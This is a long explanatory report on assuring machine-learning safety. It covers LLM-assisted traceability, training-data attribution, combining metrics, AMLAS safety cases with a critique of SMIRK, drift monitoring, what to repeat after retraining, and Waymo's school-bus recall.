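Many projects don't notice that traceability links are missing until an assessor asks for them. Language models can help restore links between requirements and code. For the detector, this code is mainly the pre-processing, post-processing and decision logic. Researchers measure precision, the share of proposed links that are right, and recall, the share of real links that the method finds. Recall usually matters more because, as *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) notes, overlooking a real link is typically worse than proposing a false one.

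*Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for linking requirements to code on three standard software projects. The existing method first retrieves the files whose wording resembles the requirement, then asks a model about each. In one example, six files implement a function that lets a tourist submit feedback about a site, but existing methods found only the two whose vocabulary was close to the requirement's. The alternatives give a model the entire code, either in one pass or in a debate in which one model argues for links, another argues against them and a third decides.

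| Method | Precision | Recall | Proposals to check per 100 real links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval first | 43.6% | 42.3% | about 97 |
| One model, all the code | 17.8% | 80.9% | about 455 |
| Debate | 24.5% | 71.0% | about 290 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the average precision and recall. Real links make up only about 1 to 5 per cent of the pairs of requirements and files in such projects, so a person would otherwise have to examine 2,000 to 10,000 pairs, far more than even 455 proposals. But with the method that finds the most links, over four in five proposals are wrong, and about a fifth of the real links are still missing.

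Other results depend heavily on the task. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports a recall of about 60 to 70 per cent and describes this as insufficient without human oversight. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) reports high precision but a recall of only 47 to 75 per cent, and some links pointed to code that was not in the supplied material.

Checking existing links seems easier than finding lost ones. Niu and colleagues' method checked 2,132 pairs of requirements for vehicle fault codes with 98.87 per cent accuracy, or about 24 errors. Of the missing links it proposed, 85.5 per cent were correct. All the stakeholder requirements in the study followed one of four patterns, so results would probably be worse for freely worded requirements. When most links are valid, accuracy can also be high even if a checker misses many of the invalid ones, so a safety team also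 needs to know what share of the invalid links it caught.

*ReqToCode* (2026) points out that every recovery method works after the fact, and proposes building the links into the code from the start. This makes even more sense for datasets and training runs, because a language model can guess from a file's contents which requirement it implements, but has no comparable way to work out which of two nearly identical datasets produced a set of weights.

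### Which training examples shaped an output

Some people also use "traceability" to mean identifying the training examples that influenced a particular output, which specialists call training-data attribution. The records can show that an image was in the training set, but not whether it influenced that output.

The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model's output is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Suppose a very simple model estimates distance by averaging its four training labels, which are 10, 10, 10 and 30 metres. Its estimate is 15 metres. Without the last label the estimate would be 10 metres, so that label raised it by 5 metres.

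Retraining a detector once for each of a million images is impossible, so researchers estimate the effect instead. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics. If θ stands for the model's parameters, removing example z from n examples changes them by approximately

Δθ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H describes how the average loss curves around the current parameters. In the example, with the loss ½(θ − y)² for a label y, the gradient for the last label is 15 − 30 = −15 and H is 1. The estimated change is −15/4, or −3.75 metres, when the true change is −5. With 1,000 labels, the estimate would be within 0.1 per cent of the true value.

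Influence is much harder to estimate in a deep network. H has a row and a column for each of the network's millions of weights, so researchers have to approximate it, and the loss does not curve as evenly as it does in the example. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

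Such estimates are hard to test by removing single images, because random variation between training runs can be larger than the effect of one image. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) instead remove many images at once. They train models on random subsets of the data, use the estimated influences to predict each model's output, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A score of 1 is perfect, and random guessing would score about 0.

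In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom wrote that estimates from existing methods for large networks often correlated only weakly with the truth. Their method came close to a perfect score by calculating how each example affected the parameters throughout training. It has to work back through the whole training run for every output it explains, and the result applies to that run, with its random choices. Different images may cause the same error in a model trained with another seed.

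Developers can use attribution to choose which training images to inspect first. If several of the images that most influenced a missed sign have wrong labels, developers can correct those labels, retrain a few times, and check whether the detector now finds the sign. They should compare the result with models retrained after changing the same number of randomly chosen labels. But attribution can identify only images that are in the dataset. If a detector misses wheelchair users because the training set contains hardly any, the most influential images will be of other things, and developers will find the cause sooner by comparing the dataset with the operational design domain.

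### Perfect records of an unsafe system

A team can have complete and correct links and still build a dangerous system. Gava notes that a system may fulfil flawed requirements without meeting people's needs, and asks whether "pedestrian" includes a person in a wheelchair. If the requirement, the labelling instructions and the tests all leave out wheelchair users, forward coverage can be 100 per cent even if the car fails to brake for them.

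Niu and colleagues argue that end-to-end traceability would have exposed the error that caused the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, in which one piece of software produced imperial units where the mission required metric ones. This seems to overstate what traceability can do, because a database could have correctly linked the requirement to that software while the software still produced the wrong units. Someone would have had to follow the link and test the output.

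A traceability score is not evidence of a low miss rate, so an assessor should not let a high score compensate for weak test results. The traceability links are still useful because several kinds of safety work depend on them.

The clearest benefit is impact analysis, which determines what a change or a fault affects. If the team learns that one camera was out of focus throughout March, good provenance records let it find the affected images, the dataset versions that contain them, the models trained or tested on those versions, and the aircraft that carry those models. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) calls a link "executable" if software can use it to locate both ends, even across different tools, so that the team doesn't have to search by hand.

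Good records also limit how much work a change requires. EASA lists which of its objectives apply again when an applicant reuses an approved model. If the detector moves to a new processor, the applicant has to repeat most of the implementation and testing on that hardware but can take credit for the earlier data and training. If it moves to another airport, the applicant needs new data and has to repeat most of the learning and verification. An applicant can take credit for earlier work only by showing which data and training produced the approved model.

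In an audit, traceability links let the assessor choose what to examine instead of accepting the team's selection. The assessor can trace a hazard forward to its test results and a randomly chosen logged output back to its requirement. In doing so, the assessor may find, for example, that the labelling instructions mention only people on foot and leave out wheelchair users.

After an accident, investigators can also use the links to find every other vehicle with the same build. The operator can then restrict those vehicles while the investigators work out why the detector failed.

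## Combining the measures into a safety case

Once a team has measured several models, the results often favour different ones, partly because improving one property can make another worse. Adversarial training, for example, often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose a team has to choose between two pedestrian detectors:

| | Recall | Robustness | Explanation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
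| Model A | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Model B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Here, recall is the share of pedestrians the model finds in good conditions, and robustness is the share it finds in fog, the worst condition in its operational design domain. The explanation score is the share of planted faults that reviewers find using the model's explanations.

### Weighted scores

Model A has the higher average, but only because all three criteria have equal weight. With weights of 0.4 for recall, 0.4 for robustness and 0.2 for explanation, model B scores 0.858 and model A scores 0.852. Anyone who already knows the scores can find weights that favour either model, so the team should fix the weights before testing.

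An average also lets a good result on one criterion make up for a bad one on another. With equal weights, A's lead of 0.15 in explanation counts two and a half times as much as its lead of 0.06 in recall. But the difference in recall means that B misses four times as many pedestrians as A in good conditions (8 per cent compared with 2 per cent), and better explanations would not help the car avoid hitting them.

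Recall and robustness can be combined without arbitrary weights because both concern missed pedestrians. If 4 per cent of encounters happen in fog, A misses 0.96 × 2 + 0.04 × 30, or about 3.1 per cent of all pedestrians, and B misses 0.96 × 8 + 0.04 × 15, or about 8.3 per cent. B would miss fewer than A only if fog made up more than about 29 per cent of encounters.

### Minimum thresholds

A robustness floor of 0.80 rules out model A, even though A misses fewer pedestrians overall. This makes sense only if the floor is well justified. Suppose the hazard analysis allows the car to miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in fog, and the car has a radar that misses 1 in 200, with errors independent of the camera's. The camera-based detector can then miss up to 1 in 5, because 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001, so the floor is 0.80. With model A, the car would miss 1.5 in 1,000. The team could still use A if it changed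 the system, for instance by adding fog detection that prevents the car from driving in fog.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists other sources for acceptance criteria: the performance of an existing system, established standards, and the judgement of experts and users. Experts may rely on physics, such as braking distances, or on the law and their experience of similar systems.

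Many published floors have a weaker basis. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe an open-source braking system that has to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 per cent. They took this figure from AMLAS, which uses it only as an example of a requirement, and then confirmed in tests that their system could reach it. The tests show that the figure is achievable, but not that missing the other 7 per cent is acceptable. An assessor who finds the same number in several projects should check whether anyone derived it.

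Chance also affects which models pass, so the team should compare the floor with the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. If B finds 85 of 100 pedestrians in fog, the lower end is about 0.77, which is below the floor. If B finds 850 of 1,000, the lower end is about 0.83.

Floors do not help a team choose among the models that pass them. AMLAS gives the example of five models that all exceed the minimum accuracy for each of ten classes, but each does better on a particular class, so the best choice may differ between country roads and towns. A sensible procedure is to apply the derived floors first and then compare the remaining models by the harm their errors would cause. If no model passes, the team should improve the data or change the system rather than lower the floors.

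### Methods that let criteria interact

Multi-criteria methods offer a compromise between averages and floors. Researchers in Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI for critical systems, proposed such methods in *Towards a Holistic Approach for AI Trustworthiness Assessment* (2023). The Choquet integral, a standard tool in this field, assigns a weight to each criterion and to every combination of criteria.

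Suppose the team gives a weight of 1 to all three criteria together, 0.9 to recall with robustness, 0.5 to recall with explanation, and 0.4 to recall alone. Model A reaches 0.70 on everything, so that part counts in full. It reaches another 0.20 only on recall and explanation, and a final 0.08 only on recall:

A: 0.70 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.832

B: 0.75 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.4 = 0.868

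Model B now ranks first because high recall adds little to the score unless robustness is also high. The method can express this preference, which an ordinary average cannot, but it needs six weights besides the total for three criteria and 1,022 for ten. The result still depends on people's judgement, and a score of 0.868 does not correspond to any number of accidents.

In *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms for Engineering AI-Based Safety-Critical Systems*, Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues propose assessing trust in a system through risk management and an assurance case, the more general form of a safety case, rather than a single total score. Their poster sorts 24 qualities by engineering discipline, with robustness under safety and cybersecurity, explainability under human-AI interaction and traceability under algorithm engineering. This approach is better for safety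 decisions because a reader can challenge each step of an argument separately. Multi-criteria scores are more useful for narrowing down a long list of acceptable designs.

### Quality models and audit catalogues

ISO/IEC 25059 is an international standard that extends a quality model for ordinary software to AI systems. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* explains that the standard had to change the definition of functional correctness because machine-learning systems do not usually give correct results in every situation. The new product qualities include robustness, transparency and intervenability (whether people can step in), but not traceability. iTeh's *ISO/IEC TS 25058:2024* (2024), a summary of the companion guidance on evaluation, lists robustness under reliability, transparency under usability and intervenability under security.

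According to ISO (2023), teams can check whether their requirements are complete by comparing them with the standard's quality model. A team that has set a requirement only for recall might notice that it has none for robustness. The standard does not specify how robust the product must be. ISO is preparing a new edition.

The TRUSTIFAI audit catalogue is closer to an examination. It grew out of a project that the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and Johannes Kepler University Linz began in 2019, and its first version appeared in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021). According to TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), the current catalogue covers secure software development, functional trustworthiness, and ethics and data protection. It includes risk-dependent minimum requirements and statistical tests on independent samples. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Solution* describes how auditors check the requirements, examine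 documents, interview staff, and inspect the model and its protection against manipulation. Certification is limited to supervised learning.

ISO/IEC 25059 is most useful at the start of a project, when the team can still add requirements, and the catalogue once there is a product to test. The catalogue's main strength is its independent samples, because developers cannot tune a model to data they have never had. But the value of a sample is limited by how well its domain is defined, so the developer also has to argue that the tests together cover the hazards.

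### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common structure for safety cases, made up of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result or other record that establishes a fact. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

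For the aircraft braking system, the claim could be that the component misses fewer than 2 No Entry signs in 10,000. The evidence is a test of 15,000 approaches without a miss. The argument is that a component that missed 2 in 10,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing it. The argument holds only if the approaches were independent and resembled those in service, so both conditions become claims that need their own evidence.

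AMLAS applies this structure to a machine-learning component in six stages, and the team writes part of the argument in each:

1. In scoping, the team decides which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet. It states the assumption that these requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole system has to support.
2. The team turns them into measurable requirements on the model. These must always cover performance and robustness, but they include interpretability only if the team can link it to a safety outcome.
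3. The team collects separate data for development, internal testing and verification, and argues that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Developers train candidate models, compare them on the internal test data and record the reasons for their choice.
5. Other people verify the chosen model on data that the developers have not seen. They collect these data with the aim of making the model fail.
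6. The team integrates the model, tests the whole system, and records the errors that other parts of the system must be able to handle.

The team goes back to an earlier stage whenever a result requires it. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025), a peer-reviewed journal article, presents AMLAS and discusses its use in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

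Robustness results belong mainly in stage 5, where they directly support claims about performance. A table of recall by situation, such as the one CUBICS produces, can support a separate claim for each situation.

Explainability can support several kinds of claim. If a detector misses people pushing bicycles, explanations may support a claim that the developers have found the cause, but a new test has to show that they have fixed it. A user study can support a claim that pilots reject enough wrong alerts. If the model is simple enough to read, an assessor can check its rules directly. In a car that brakes by itself, no driver reads an explanation before the car brakes, so Model A's better explanation score matters only if the safety case contains a claim about finding faults during development.

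Traceability supports confidence in the rest of the evidence, because without it the assessor cannot be sure that the test results describe the model in the car. One wrong link between a test report and a software build can invalidate every claim that depends on the report. AMLAS marks points in the argument where the reader needs a reason to trust the data or the training process, and traceability records can help supply that reason.

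### SMIRK, a published safety case

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, which runs in a driving simulator, and published the code, data and safety case. They deliberately chose an easy domain, a country road in clear daylight with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case needed 34 kinds of document and record.

When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK sends the camera image to a YOLOv5 detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a monitor compares the part of the image around the detected pedestrian with the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the object is unfamiliar, in which case SMIRK doesn't brake. Otherwise, after a few plausibility checks, it brakes at full power.

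The team identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it could brake when no pedestrian is there, which the driver can do nothing about. The monitor therefore exists to prevent the second hazard, known as ghost braking.

The simulator supplied eight human figures and five simple shapes, such as cones and pyramids. The team divided the figures among the three datasets, so the verification data contained only people the detector had not seen in training. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model led the verification, with these results:

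| Requirement | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% of pedestrians found within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most 1% of five-image sequences with more than one miss | 0.13% | 2.3% |

In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity and avoided 23 collisions. It never braked for a geometric shape. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and SMIRK hardly slowed the car before impact.

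Borg and colleagues acknowledge SMIRK's limits and say that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes vary little, so the detector has seen few things that are not pedestrians. It often misses people who are partly outside the picture and children more than 80 metres away. The monitor is so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres.

The industrial partners were also worried about liability, so the team removed most of the records of which partner had contributed what. A safety case for a real product would need those records, because an assessor has to know who did the work and whether the verifiers were independent.

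### What an assessor can find in it

A simple first check is to compare each requirement with the limit in the test report. SMIRK's fourth requirement is that at most 1 per cent of sequences contain more than one miss, but the test report uses a limit of 3 per cent. The result was 2.3 per cent, which is within the report's limit but does not meet the requirement. The safety case nevertheless concludes that the component meets all its requirements.

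The assessor should then look for groups that do worse than the average. Within 50 metres, the monitor raised the number of misses from 165 to 2,927, which is still below the 7 per cent limit. But the verification data contain only three people: a woman, a child and a male road worker. The monitor raised misses from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 54 to 2,600 for the road worker.

All the extra misses occurred within 50 metres, since the total for all distances rose by the same number. The three figures appear in almost the same number of images, so the component probably missed the road worker in 8 to 9 per cent of images at that range, above the 7 per cent limit. A likely reason is that the monitor's training data included no work clothes. Within 50 metres, the complete component missed the road worker about ten times as often as the child, although Borg and colleagues describe children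 as the most difficult group.

The false-detection rate of 0.21 per cent is also misleading. About half of the detector's 330 false detections within 80 metres were children with badly fitting bounding boxes, for whom braking would have been right. The others were pyramids mistaken for people. The rate looks low because nearly all of the 208,884 verification images contain a pedestrian. Only about 1,000 show a shape, and the detector on its own mistook the shape for a person in about one in six of those.

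These figures show that SMIRK needs some protection against ghosts, but the monitor makes it worse at finding road workers. Accepting more misses assumes that the driver will brake. The team states this assumption but does not test it, and drivers may pay less attention once they trust the system. Under AMLAS, developers should account for such automation bias when they assign safety requirements.

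Reused test data can make results look better than they are. Suppose 20 models each have a true recall of 0.90, and a team tests them all on the same 1,000 pedestrians. If their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 0.918 by luck. The same happens if developers keep adjusting a model after it fails verification and retest it on the same images. SMIRK's developers avoided this by setting the detector's threshold on development data. But only 12 of the 25 simulated drives used pedestrian figures reserved for verification. Four used a businessman from the training data, and nine used figures from the internal tests.

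With 95 per cent confidence, 25 random, independent drives without a failure would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 11 per cent of cases. The team chose the drives to cover pairs of conditions, not at random, so the results do not support even that claim.

### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may look mainly for evidence that it is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and proposed that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

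The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that those responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the work as a paperwork exercise and left 40 per cent of the hazards open. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer, and renaming them "risk cases" to draw attention to what could go wrong.

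Other defenders of safety cases want authors to record their doubts. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University call a possible reason for doubt a defeater. A team using their method lists reasons why a claim may be false, why the evidence may be unreliable, and why the claim may not follow even from good evidence. The team then tries to rule out each defeater and leaves any that remain visible in the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend actively searching for defeaters in *Assurance 2.0* (2020).

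For SMIRK, a useful defeater would have been "the monitor may reject people in unfamiliar clothes". The team could have checked it just by comparing the misses for each figure, which it had already calculated. The method depends on somebody thinking of the right doubt, so a person with no stake in approval should write part of the list. The number of resolved doubts doesn't measure safety, because a single unresolved doubt may be serious enough to stop the project.

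Evidence that safety cases work is limited. In a 2017 report for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed over 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits and set out the evidence for and against each. Practitioners can describe how they use safety cases, but their accounts cannot show whether the method prevents accidents. Comparing accident rates is difficult because regulators usually change other rules when they introduce safety cases.

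Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found faulty reasoning in real safety arguments (*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, 2006). Graydon and Holloway (2017) showed that proposed techniques for calculating how confident a reader should be in a safety argument can give implausible results. An assessor should therefore distrust a safety case that ends in a single confidence figure.

SMIRK offers some evidence for both sides. Inspections, independent verification and publication in a scientific journal did not stop the team from concluding that all requirements were met. But the team also published its requirements, data and results by group, so an outsider can find the problems with simple arithmetic, which would not have been possible with a certificate that left out the underlying argument.

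### Safety cases for newer AI systems

Researchers have been adapting safety cases to general-purpose AI models since at least 2024. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from the model to the whole system. The nuclear industry, which has long relied on safety cases, is also studying their use for AI. Britain's nuclear regulator has published *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by Adelard, a consultancy that specialises in safety cases.

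Lee and colleagues explain why the classical method does not fit general-purpose models well. Engineers specify what a braking system should do before they build it, but developers of a large language model discover many of its abilities only after training. A safety case for such a model therefore has to change as tests reveal new abilities. Lee and colleagues provide reusable templates for safety cases of this kind and apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates government tenders.

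Such a system often has no agreed right answer to compare its output with. Pedestrian detectors are easier to assess because a test can establish whether someone was in front of the car. Where there is no agreed answer, developers may argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Lee and colleagues point out that often nobody certified the existing people or software either. A comparison can show that a new system does not add risk, but not that the existing risk is acceptable.

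The other difficulty Lee and colleagues describe is that a supplier may update its model without telling the company that uses it, and the safety case then no longer describes the system in use. This can affect any product that relies on a supplier's model. A car maker can avoid it by storing a fixed version of the detector in the car. A company that reaches a model over the internet needs a contract that guarantees a fixed version, or at least notice of every change and enough time to repeat the tests.

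## Keeping the evidence valid in operation

A safety case can go out of date even if the model stays the same. For example, a town may replace its streetlamps, electric scooters may become popular, grit may scratch a camera lens, or drivers may become less attentive. Each change makes some test results less relevant to the cars in use. Retraining is a more abrupt change, because most of the test results then apply to the previous model.

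### Assumptions, indicators and alarms

Before release, the team lists everything the safety case assumes about the surroundings, the hardware and the people involved. For each assumption it chooses an indicator to measure in service, a level that sets off an alarm, and a response. For the pedestrian detector, part of the list could look like this (the values are invented):

| Assumption | Indicator | Alarm level | Response |
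|---|---|---|---|
| Fog accounts for about 4% of encounters | Share of encounters in fog each month | 8% | Recalculate the overall miss rate; restrict use in fog if it is too high |
| The camera is as sharp as in the tests | Sharpness of lane markings in the image | 10% below the value at release | Warn the driver and switch off automatic braking until a repair |
| Camera and radar rarely miss the same person | Joint misses in reviewed recordings | 3 in 10,000 encounters | Reopen the calculation for the two channels |
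| Drivers still watch the road | Median reaction time to a warning | 1.5 seconds | Redesign the warning |

Before release, the team should decide how to respond to alarms and name someone with the authority to carry out those responses. Once a fleet is earning money, acting on an alarm costs revenue, so people will be tempted to explain the alarm away.

### Detecting drift

Engineers call a distribution shift that develops during operation drift. One way to detect it is a chi-squared test, which compares the number of cases in each category with the number expected. Suppose the team samples 300 encounters in a month and compares them with the weather shares in the operational design domain:

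| | Clear | Overcast | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 135 | 105 | 42 | 12 | 6 |
| Observed | 124 | 98 | 45 | 26 | 7 |

The test statistic is

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 0.90 + 0.47 + 0.21 + 16.33 + 0.17 ≈ 18.1.

With five categories, this value exceeds 13.3 by chance only 1 per cent of the time, so the weather has probably changed. Nearly all of the difference comes from fog. At this threshold, a monthly test gives a false alarm about once in eight years, and a team with 50 such indicators would get one every two months.

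The test assumes that encounters are independent, so 300 encounters from a few drives on one foggy morning could set off the alarm. The expected shares should match the season. In a large fleet, even trivial changes become statistically significant. With 300,000 encounters, a rise in fog from 4.0 to 4.2 per cent, with an equal fall in clear weather, gives a value of about 33. The alarm should therefore also require a minimum size of change, such as the 8 per cent limit in the first table.

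Drift does not necessarily make a detector worse. If it misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in all weathers, more fog does not change its miss rate. If it misses 10 per cent in fog and 1 per cent otherwise, the increase in fog in the example raises the overall miss rate from about 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. A new camera with slightly warmer colours changes every image, but the detector may still find the same people.

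Performance can also fall without visible drift. Suppose scooter riders increase from 0.1 to 1 per cent of encounters, and the detector misses half of them. The overall miss rate rises by about 0.4 percentage points, although the mix of weather, light and speed stays the same. The right response can also change while the images do not, which is called concept drift. This happens, for example, when a new law requires cars to stop for school buses on the other side of the road.

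Developers can estimate before release how well a model will perform under such changes by training it on earlier data and testing it on later data. In *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Scaramuzza and Tamburri did this for a robot that buries power cables in the seabed. They trained a model on data from the cables buried so far, tested it on the next one, and repeated this for each cable in turn. A random split would have put data from later cables into the training set. The model predicted harmful loads on the robot's cable guide up to three minutes ahead with an AUROC of 0.84.

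### Missing labels and shadow mode

The cable robot's developers can check each prediction against the measured load within minutes. A car's failure to detect a pedestrian usually causes no accident, because the pedestrian is on the pavement or the driver brakes, so someone has to find the failure in a recording.

Suppose people label 500 randomly chosen pedestrians a week, and the detector normally misses 1.2 per cent of them, or 6 a week. An alarm set at 12 misses a week goes off by chance about once a year. If the miss rate doubles, the alarm goes off in just over half of weeks, so the team waits about two weeks on average. If labelling takes another three weeks, the cars drive for about five weeks with a detector that misses twice as many people.

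Operational records can be a cheaper source of labels, but they are often imprecise. For one cable, Scaramuzza and Tamburri found that the daily report recorded a working period of nearly three hours, but the sensors showed that trenching began many minutes after the reported start. They used the sensor data instead.

In shadow mode, a model runs in the vehicle and the system records its outputs without acting on them. Herd and colleagues describe such outputs as "safe probes", which supply evidence for their estimates of performance in each situation. Shadow mode does not supply labels, but it can reduce the number needed to compare two models. Suppose a new detector runs beside the old one, and people check only the recordings in which just one of them reported a pedestrian. If they find 250 real pedestrians whom only the new detector reported and 150 whom only the old one reported, the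 new detector missed 100 fewer people. This comparison cannot reveal pedestrians whom both detectors missed.

Shadow mode also cannot show what would have happened if the new model had acted. Even if the new model would have steered further left, the next camera image comes from the old model's path. The method therefore suits a detector better than a controller. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes shadow deployment in a range of possible clinical evidence, from old patient data to prospective studies.

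### What to repeat after retraining

A retrained model can perform better on average and still fail in new cases. Suppose the old detector missed 200 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the retrained one misses 150. The retrained detector finds 150 of the 200 that the old one missed, but misses 100 that the old one found. If 60 of those 100 are among the 300 wheelchair users in the test set, misses in that group could have risen from 6 (2 per cent) to 66 (22 per cent).

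The team therefore has to compare the two models case by case. A few training runs that differ only in their random seed show how many new failures to expect by chance. For cases linked to a past incident, the team should accept no new failures.

| Evidence for the old model | What to do after retraining |
|---|---|
| Miss rates and false detections | Measure again for each condition, using some fresh data |
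| Results in fog, glare and blur | Repeat them all, because an improvement in one may come with a loss in another |
| Adversarial searches, certificates and proofs | Start again, because they apply only to the old weights |
| Calibration, safety margins and runtime monitors | Refit any that depend on the model's outputs or internal values, then test them |
| Attributions and planted-fault tests | Recalculate them, since the old ones describe the old model |
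| User studies | Repeat them if the errors or explanations that users see have changed |
| Tests of the whole system | Repeat them, because other parts may have relied on the old model's behaviour |

The hazard analysis and the checks on unchanged labels usually remain valid. The last row is easy to neglect when the new model does well on its own tests.

### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for American school buses displaying red lights or a stop arm, then drove on too early. Waymo explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

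The software already had a feature that moves the car if it is blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

The change relied on the older feature still working safely with the new predictions, but the feature did not. Waymo does not state in the filing whether the change involved retraining, but a retrained model could disrupt another part of the system in the same way. Testing the predictions alone might not have revealed the problem, because the dangerous decision came from the older feature.

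Waymo's field monitoring found the first known case, which occurred on 22 September, soon after the release reached much of the fleet. NHTSA learned from the media about an incident in Atlanta on the same date and opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). That month, Waymo's engineers identified the cause while analysing a rise in such events. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. At the weekly rate NHTSA gives, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in those eight weeks. Waymo counted 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

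In the filing, Waymo mentions "successful validation" of the fix but gives no test, number of bus encounters or pass mark. On 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, what tests it had done or planned, and what the values were for all the measures it used to assess safety.

Waymo announced the recall two days later. The company considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times after counting 19 incidents, as NHTSA's Topka (2025) reminded the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo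 Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) and has not yet determined the probable cause. Even if the November fix worked exactly as intended, it could not have prevented this, because the car relied on a wrong answer from a person, so testing only the repaired feature cannot show that the hazard is gone.

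On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

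The number of citations is a poor indicator, because it depends on how many buses have cameras, how strictly authorities enforce the law and how long the school holidays last. A count of encounters would make the claim much easier to judge. If the cars had encountered 1,000 stopped buses without a violation, the violation rate would be below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided that the encounters were independent and someone had checked them all.

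Waymo later narrowed its operating conditions in response to another problem. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways after they entered construction zones, and that Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide while it worked on a remedy. A similar restriction for school hours, agreed in advance, would have kept the cars away from most school buses until Waymo had tested the fix.

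### Change plans agreed beforehand

Makers of AI-enabled medical devices can agree future updates with the FDA in a predetermined change control plan. Healthcare Dive traces the idea to an FDA discussion paper from 2019 and explains that it addresses the problem of "locked" models, which cannot change after the device goes on sale. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts. For software that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays, they might contain the following:

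- The planned modifications: the maker will retrain the model twice a year on images from additional types of X-ray machine.
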